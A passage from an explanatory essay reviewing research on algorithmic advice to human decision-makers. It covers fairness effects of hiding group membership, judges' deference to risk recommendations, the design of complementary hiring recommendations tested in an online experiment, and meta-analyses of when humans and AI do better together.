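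Some of the automated methods use race while building the model, even if the finished model does not use it. Some lenders avoid such methods because they fear that regulators would call this disparate treatment. The study's models had not gone through the testing and revision that a lender's own models would, and the credit bureau required the researchers to hide what some variables meant. Because no one knows the true causes of the disparities in real data, the study could only compare the tools with one another and with simple benchmarks.

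### When a person has the last word

All of this assumes that the lender carries out the algorithm's choices directly, but many algorithms only advise. A judge may see a risk score and still decide on bail herself. In *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021) show that hiding a protected characteristic from the algorithm can then have the opposite effect from the one it has in the automation benchmark, where the algorithm decides without a person.

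Suppose someone has to estimate test scores for people from two equally large groups. She believes that group A averages 70 and group B 60, a gap of 10. The true averages are 71 and 69, a gap of 2. She wants to be accurate and isn't hostile to group B. When she sees an average from the algorithm, she gives it a weight of 0.8 and her own belief a weight of 0.2. The table shows her expected estimates.

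| Who decides, and what the algorithm uses | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm, ignoring group | 70 | 70 | 0 |
| Algorithm, using group | 71 | 69 | 2 |
| Person, shown the group-blind average | 74 | 64 | 10 |
| Person, shown the average for each group | 70.8 | 67.2 | 3.6 |

She learns from the group-blind average of 70 that her overall guess of 65 was too low, so she raises it to 69. She learns nothing about the difference between the groups, so she still places A five points above the middle and B five below. With separate averages, she corrects that belief too, and the gap falls from 10 points to 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Her estimates also become more accurate for both groups. Under automation, by contrast, using group membership improves accuracy but widens the gap.

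The result depends on her being willing to learn. Someone who won't change her beliefs would give the data no weight, and the gap would stay at 10 whatever the algorithm showed. The model also leaves out people who prefer group A, who might not act on better information either. In lending, a score that varies by race would again conflict with the ban on disparate treatment, even if it helped a loan officer correct her beliefs. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that legal and ethical considerations outside their model could lead to a different conclusion.

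They also ran an experiment in which 1,241 online participants made 14,248 guesses about how well other people had done on a maths test. The test-takers were 207 men and 189 women from an earlier study. Participants saw each person's age, gender and education, along with an average score for a group of test-takers, and earned more for accurate guesses. Across six conditions, the average covered all test-takers, those in the same age range, or those with the same age range and education, and in each case it either combined men and women or covered only the person's own gender.

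When Gillis and colleagues weighted the profiles to match the full group of test-takers, they found that participants who saw combined averages rated women lower than men, although the women had done better. Among participants who saw gender-specific averages, the difference was indistinguishable from zero, as the model predicts. These participants still failed to see that the women had done better.

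Gillis and colleagues call these results preliminary, and their further analysis complicates them. When they compared men and women with the same mix of ages and education, participants who saw combined averages rated the two about equally. So the bias in the main result seems to come less from marking women down than from misreading what education meant for each gender. Fewer of the women had four-year degrees, and participants who took the lack of one as a sign of weak maths would underrate women overall, even if they never rated a woman below a man with the same profile. In this balanced comparison, gender-specific averages made the ratings more accurate but widened the gap between men and women, because participants now rated the women higher.

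## Designing algorithms that advise people

In the maths-test experiment, gender-specific averages affected people's guesses by changing what they believed. Advice can also change what people stand to lose. A judge who releases a defendant against an algorithm's recommendation may face awkward questions if the defendant then commits a crime, while a judge who followed a mistaken recommendation can cite it as a defence. In *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2022) work out how this affects decisions and how to design advice that takes it into account.

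### When advice becomes a default

Suppose that detaining a harmless defendant and releasing one who commits a crime are equally bad. A judge should then release anyone whose risk of offending is 50% or less. But if the algorithm has recommended detention, her rule becomes

release if risk ≤ *h* / (*h* + *r* + *Δ*),

where *h* is the cost of detaining a harmless person, *r* the cost of releasing an offender, and *Δ* the extra cost to her of releasing an offender against advice. If all three equal 1, the cut-off falls to 33%, and she will detain a defendant with a 40% risk whom she ought to release. She isn't doing this because she has learned something from the algorithm, since the 40% already takes its recommendation into account.

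The extra cost may come from audits, lawsuits or public criticism, but it may also be psychological. In prospect theory, people judge outcomes against a reference point and feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point and losses count twice as much as gains, *Δ* is 1 in this example. A recommendation to release would instead raise the cut-off to 67%.

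If *Δ* is very large and the judge knows much more than the algorithm, she will follow poor advice against her better judgement, and her decisions can be worse than with no advice. When *Δ* is zero, a recommendation that she interprets correctly can't make her decisions worse on average.

Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* provides some evidence of this from real courts, using a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, which is consistent with advice changing the consequences judges face for a decision.

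One remedy is to give the distorting recommendation less often, and another is to withhold advice in some cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that, if silence carries no extra penalty for the judge, some policy of advice and silence makes her decisions at least as good on average as both her unaided decisions and the algorithm's. Never giving advice leaves the judge's unaided decisions unchanged. Always recommending the algorithm's choice does at least as well as the algorithm, because the judge overrides it only when she is confident enough to accept the extra risk. The designer can pick whichever policy is better, and a mixture may be better still, but a gain isn't guaranteed.

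Withholding a score can improve a judge's decision even though it gives her less information. Suppose the true risk is the average of two scores out of 100, the algorithm's from past records and the judge's from the hearing. The algorithm's score is 52 and hers is 30, so the risk is 41% and she should release the defendant. But she reads the 52 as advice to detain, which lowers her cut-off for detention from 50% to 33%, and she detains him. If the algorithm withholds all scores between 45 and 55, she assumes 50, estimates the risk at 40% and releases him. Withholding the score will sometimes cause a mistake, but only when the risk is close to 50% and a mistake does little harm.

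The model assumes that the judge and the designer agree on how bad each mistake is. If the judge were much too lenient by the designer's standards, pressure to follow the algorithm could improve her decisions.

### Three messages and four responses

Human–AI complementarity means that a person assisted by an algorithm decides better than either the person or the algorithm alone. McLaughlin and Spiess cite a 2021 review by Hemmer and colleagues, in which the assisted person did best in only 16 of the 53 articles that compared all three.

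In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (2024, revised November 2026), McLaughlin and Spiess set out a more general way to design advice. They ask what a person would do after each message the algorithm might send, and no longer assume a particular reason why people follow recommendations.

Take a manager who decides whether to hire an applicant. The algorithm can send "hire", "don't hire" or no recommendation. Her active decision is what she does when it sends none. With two possible decisions after each of three messages, there are eight possible patterns of response. The monotonicity assumption is that a recommendation can only move her towards the action it recommends, never away from it. That leaves four patterns:

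| Response to this applicant | After "don't hire" | After no recommendation | After "hire" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores advice and hires | Hires | Hires | Hires |
| Ignores advice and rejects | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |
| Complies, but would hire without advice | Rejects | Hires | Hires |
| Complies, but would reject without advice | Rejects | Rejects | Hires |

So her active decision and her compliance are enough to describe her behaviour. She may comply for one applicant and not for another. Her decision and her compliance can also change with the rule that generates the messages, because a "hire" recommendation means little if the algorithm recommends hiring everyone.

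The framework borrows from instrumental variables, which Spiess had studied in his dissertation. Suppose a job centre offers training by lottery, with the lottery as the instrument. Some winners don't attend, and some losers find training elsewhere. Imbens and Angrist showed in 1994 that, under a similar monotonicity assumption, researchers can still measure the effect of training on compliers, the people who train if they win and don't if they lose. In hiring, the recommendation corresponds to the lottery and the job offer to the training. The analogy fails if the recommendation affects the company other than through the hiring decision, for example if a manager supervises a new employee more closely because she hired him against the recommendation.

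A "hire" recommendation makes a difference only for applicants the manager would otherwise reject but will hire if advised to. The designer should therefore consider the quality of those applicants. The automation benchmark instead uses the average quality of everyone who looks the same to the algorithm, including applicants the manager would hire anyway.

If managers follow every recommendation, the automation benchmark is the best recommendation rule when the algorithm must always recommend something, or when managers' own choices are no better on average than the algorithm's for any group of applicants it can tell apart. The second condition holds if managers know nothing that the algorithm lacks. If managers follow all advice but decide some cases better than the algorithm, the best rule is triage, in which the algorithm gives advice only where it does better than they do. This assumes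 that the algorithm's presence doesn't change how managers decide the remaining cases.

### The hiring experiment

McLaughlin and Spiess tested these ideas in a preregistered online experiment. Each of 1,083 subjects made 25 decisions about hypothetical applicants and earned a $2 bonus if one randomly chosen decision was correct. Subjects saw the job each applicant wanted, while the algorithm's only input was a personality type from A to E. The job and the type together determined whether the applicant was good. All subjects could consult a chart of the whole applicant pool and an explanation of their algorithm.

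Of the five applicants of each type, two were for engineering, two for sales and one for communications. The table shows which applicants were good and what each of the four algorithms recommended.

| Type | Good applicants | Predictive | Complementary | Triage | Complementary triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Engineers | Don't hire | Don't hire | Don't hire | Don't hire |
| B and C | Engineers, sales | Hire | Hire | None | None |
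| D | All | Hire | Hire | Hire | Hire |
| E | Engineers, communications | Hire | Don't hire | Hire | Don't hire |

Someone who knew only the jobs would do best by hiring everyone for engineering and sales, and would get 19 of the 25 right, or 76%. The predictive rule, which is the automation benchmark for this task, uses only the types. It rejects type A, hires everyone else, and also gets 76% right.

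In one example, a bad type-E candidate applies for sales. A subject without advice knows that 60% of sales applicants are good and should hire. The predictive algorithm also recommends hiring, because three of the five type-E applicants are good. But two of those three are engineers, and subjects don't need advice on engineers because they know that all of them are good. Only one of the other three type-E applicants is good, so the complementary algorithm recommends "don't hire", which is right for this applicant. The triage algorithm recommends hiring, and the complementary triage algorithm recommends against it. For a type-E engineer, the complementary algorithm's "don't hire" is wrong, but the subject knows enough to override it.

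The next table shows the percentage of correct decisions. The first column shows what that percentage would be if subjects had followed every recommendation and otherwise decided like the control group, which received no advice. The last column shows the highest percentage a perfect reasoner could reach knowing only the job and the message. Both columns are calculated from the applicant pool and the control group's choices.

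| Algorithm | Following all advice | Actual subjects | Perfect reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | – | 69.5 | 76 |
| Predictive | 76 | 76.2 | 84 |
| Triage | 75 | 78.8 | 92 |
| Complementary triage | 71 | 80.1 | 96 |
| Complementary | 72 | 81.6 | 92 |

McLaughlin and Spiess call the value in the first column the triage effect. The response effect is the change that occurs because people don't behave that way. For the complementary algorithm, the triage effect is 72% and the response effect adds almost 10 percentage points, largely because subjects overrode the bad advice about engineers. For the predictive algorithm, the response effect is close to zero. A designer who compared the two algorithms by their own accuracy would have picked the predictive one, which helped people less.

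Subjects with any of the three other algorithms did significantly better than both the control group and the 76% achievable with either side's information alone. The difference between the complementary and complementary triage arms could easily be due to chance. In theory, the complementary triage algorithm should have produced the best results, and McLaughlin and Spiess think subjects may have found it too complicated.

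In the experiment, the complementary algorithm always made a recommendation, and subjects chose when to follow it. Only the two triage algorithms withheld advice. In the business school's article about this research, however, McDowell describes the complementary algorithm as making selective recommendations where a person was likely to be uncertain or wrong.

The experiment's conditions favoured complementarity, because McLaughlin and Spiess knew exactly what subjects knew, could design the advice around it, and had already screened out people who misunderstood the basic task. Still, 376 of the 961 subjects who received advice got at least one question about their algorithm wrong. The differences between algorithms were noisy and mostly insignificant in that group, but clearer among subjects who had answered correctly.

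### Designing advice without knowing what people know

Outside the laboratory, a designer may have only records of what people decided without advice and how good each applicant was. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest learning from the mistakes in those records. All type-D applicants were good, but the control group rejected about a third of them, so a "hire" message for that type can only help.

For other types, the right message depends on when people comply. The method produces the triage rule if people are no more likely to comply when they would have been wrong, and the complementary rule if they comply mainly when they would have been wrong. It is impossible to tell which is true from records of unaided decisions. These records are also often incomplete, since a company rarely finds out how a rejected applicant would have performed.

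The other approach is to try several rules at random and, for each type of applicant, keep the message from the rule that worked best. In the experiment, this procedure selects the triage rule, even though subjects did better with the complementary rule. The procedure assumes that people respond to a message the same way whichever rule produced it. If they did, the selected rule should have been the best one, apart from chance, so the result suggests that subjects were responding to the rule as a whole.

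### Spiess's public views on AI

Spiess told McDowell that the debate about AI is "really misplaced" because it is all about whether AI is better than humans. He would rather ask, "What are the complementary uses of AI?" The hiring experiment shows why this question is useful: people and algorithms with equally valuable information did better together. But the experiment gave each side information the other needed, and many real tasks don't divide so neatly between people and algorithms.

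Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever was better alone. The combination did 0.46 better than people alone when people were better than the AI, but 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

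Vaccaro and colleagues discuss an experiment that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%. In classifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% of the time and the two together 90%. Vaccaro's team suggests that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

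Knowing whether the AI is better than the human helps predict whether combining them will work. Spiess is right that this isn't enough, because a designer also needs to know what each can add. If the person knows nothing that the algorithm lacks and the algorithm uses its information well, no interface can make the pair better than the algorithm alone. The person can still be useful if the algorithm is badly trained or the law requires a human decision.

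Newer systems have not changed the overall pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to collect 1,955 results on generative AI from 420 papers, nearly all of them new to the analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35. The agents may have made errors that the small human checks missed, but the results closely match earlier findings.

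Only 171 of those 1,955 results included a test of the AI by itself. Without one, a study can't establish complementarity. A Stanford explainer by Legge (2025) pairs Spiess's remarks with research by Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues on more than 5,000 customer-support agents. With an AI assistant, the agents resolved 14% more issues per hour, and novice and low-skilled workers improved by 34%. This is good evidence that AI can help people work faster, but because the comparison is with people who had no assistant, it doesn't show how the AI would have done alone.

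Spiess also said that there isn't yet much work that takes the design of the human–AI interface seriously. That is too strong if it means that researchers have ignored the subject. *Management Science* called for papers on it in 2021, according to its *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, and McLaughlin and Spiess cite many earlier designs. His claim is better supported as a description of which designs researchers have tested. Many of the experiments in Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 analysis added explanations or confidence levels, neither of which made a significant difference on average, and only three gave people and AI separate parts of a task in advance. In the 2026 data, dividing the work was associated with better results, but that analysis was exploratory and can't show that the division caused them.

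*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) provides more direct support. In this experiment, the AI advisers were all right 66% of the time but differed in how well their stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. The better it did this, the more likely people were to outperform both their own unaided judgement and the AI. This may also help explain why confidence levels made no difference on average in the 2024 analysis, since they are useful only if they help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

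There is less evidence for Spiess's hope that algorithms could target social services. In the financial-aid experiment, good targeting did increase the number of students who filed on time, but a college could send those reminders automatically. Tutoring is different if teachers help decide which pupils get it. They may know things about a pupil that are missing from the data, but they may also defer to an algorithm for the same reasons as the judge. The hiring experiment doesn't show whether teachers would use their own knowledge or defer, since its subjects had no careers at stake and knew exactly what information the algorithm lacked.
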